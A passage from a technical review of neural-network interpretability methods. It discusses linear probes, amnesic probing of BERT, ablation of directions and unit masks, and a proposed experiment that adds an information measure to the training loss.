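| (1,0) | (3,0) | Yes | Yes | No |
| (1,1) or (−1,−1) | (1,−1) or (−1,1) | No | No | Yes |

A linear probe at least resembles the final layer of a language model, which computes its predictions from a linear function of the hidden state, but no part of a transformer resembles a set of 100 random directions. A low regularity for some label therefore doesn't show that the network has difficulty extracting it.

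The direct measures have two advantages over probes. Soft entropy needs only one pass of text per checkpoint, while probing requires training a separate probe for every layer and label set. The direct measures also include variation, which a probe misses because it estimates only mutual information.

### Removing a property from BERT

None of these methods changes the network, so they can't establish what information the network uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, and removed the directions the classifier relied on from every hidden state. They repeated both steps on what remained until a new classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing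 the most common label.

Removing any directions can damage a network, so the control was to remove the same number of random directions. The table shows the results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any directions were removed was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
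|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

For parts of speech, removing the directions that encode the property did much more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the last step of word prediction depends on them. The evidence for dependency labels is weak, because the procedure removed 738 directions from hidden states with only 768 coordinates, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, the procedure removed 820 directions for dependency labels, which left nothing useful, and accuracy fell to 4.7%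 with either kind of removal.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but apparently unused. A probe could identify them with accuracy well above the 59% baseline, yet removing information about them slightly improved word prediction. But when the word was hidden, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered prediction accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for the random control. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer require them in the last one.

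They also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with a property's importance (absolute rank correlation 0.09, p = 0.87). This is much weaker evidence than the phrase boundaries provide. With only six properties, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.8. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of information, because always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for named entities but only 11% for dependency labels. If we rank the properties by how far the probe exceeds this baseline, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy is 0.77 (p ≈ 0.07), but six properties are too few to establish whether extractable information predicts use.

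Averages over a whole property also hide differences between labels. In the experiment with hidden words, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech classes reduced accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Variation and regularity are also averages over a label set, so a single value could combine labels the network depends on heavily with labels that hardly matter to it.

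### What removal can miss

Elazar and colleagues removed only information that a linear classifier could find. In the XOR arrangement, the classifier would find nothing to remove, but a later layer could still distinguish the tokens. Something similar may have happened when they removed part-of-speech information from BERT's earlier layers. With the word visible, probes on later layers recovered much of the information, and their accuracy was only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal after removal from any of the first seven layers.

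The procedure can also remove too much. If most nouns are rare words, deleting the directions that identify nouns may also delete information about frequency, and losing either could lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT the correct labels back as extra inputs and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12-class parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels. Full recovery is some evidence that the procedure did not remove too much, but it is not conclusive, because the extra inputs and retraining alone improved accuracy by three to four points.

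Removing a single direction is an even riskier way to test whether a network needs it, as the title of *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) suggests. Suppose two coordinates both record whether a token is "bank" or "loan", and the next layer adds them together. Deleting one coordinate halves the signal but leaves its sign unchanged, so the output may be the same even though the network uses both. Training a new probe after the deletion would reveal the remaining copy.

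### Combinations of units that preserve performance

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, switched off every possible combination of units instead of one direction at a time. Their small network answers questions about 350 animals. It receives an animal and one of 36 tasks, such as naming the animal's category, and represents the task with 24 units. There are 2²⁴ ways to switch these units on or off, or about 16.8 million. Nam and colleagues call each of these a mask, and weight it by the odds of a correct answer:

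$$P(\text{mask}\mid\text{task, correct})\propto\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the accuracy with that mask. A unit is important if the successful masks almost always keep it on or almost always switch it off. Its importance is one minus the entropy, in bits, of whether it is on.

Suppose accuracy is 95% with a unit on and 50% with it off. The odds are 19 and 1, so the unit is on with a probability of 0.95, and its importance is 0.71. With the accuracies themselves as weights, the probability would be 0.66 and the importance only 0.07. Nam and colleagues chose odds because the results agreed better with other measures of the network, but the choice changes the importance tenfold here, so the absolute values have little meaning on their own.

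A unit's importance, measured by intervention, correlated with its observed activity at 0.66, but many highly active units had little importance. The total importance of a task's units correlated more closely with their total activity, at 0.92. In this network, observing activity was therefore a good way to estimate how many units a task needed, but a less reliable way to identify which ones.

Nam and colleagues also computed mutual information, but between tasks and successful masks rather than between labels and hidden states. Knowing the whole mask reduced uncertainty about the task by 82.6% on average, while knowing the state of one unit typically reduced it by about 4.2%. They conclude that the network represents tasks with groups of units. The units don't have to interact for this to be true, because 24 separate contributions of about 4% could account for the total reduction. Dependencies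 between units accounted for less than 5% of the masks' entropy.

These results come from one small architecture and one dataset. The exact calculation took nearly 100 GPU hours for 24 units, and each additional unit doubles the number of masks. An approximation needed about 1% of the computation, but its results differed measurably from the exact ones.

A probe can also predict the effect of an intervention. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching, which inserts a hidden state from one run of a model into another, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the outcomes among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 for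 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Computing disentanglement with the same outcomes as labels would show whether the measure separates hidden states that have different effects.

### Changing the measures themselves

None of these intervention studies raises or lowers regularity, variation or disentanglement to see whether performance changes. The closest result comes from Goldfeld and colleagues, who almost eliminated clustering in a small noisy classifier by penalising large weights and found that accuracy on new examples did not fall.

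We can work out the effects of some interventions without an experiment. Rotating the hidden states can change the regularity measured on single coordinates, but the network's outputs stay the same if the next layer reverses the rotation. Similarly, adding a fixed vector to all hidden states can change their soft entropy, but the outputs stay the same if the next layer subtracts that vector. A higher value of either measure therefore can't improve generalisation by itself. If the measures are causally connected to performance, the connection must involve something these changes preserve, or the way training produces the structure.

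A training experiment could look for such a connection. Soft entropy changes smoothly with the hidden states, so an experimenter can include it in the training objective:

$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction loss}-\lambda\,I(L;Z)$$

A positive λ rewards information about the label and a negative λ discourages it. The CFQ networks of Conklin and Smith would be a good test case, because those with higher bigram disentanglement tended to generalise better. An experimenter could train networks with positive, zero and negative λ for bigrams, and compare their test accuracy at the same training loss. Subtracting the average hidden state before computing the measure would stop the networks from changing the measure by moving all their states away from the origin. Another group, trained with shuffled bigram labels, would show whether any extra term in the loss has the same effect. Accuracy varied by about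 0.6 percentage points between the original runs, so ten networks per group would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 points.
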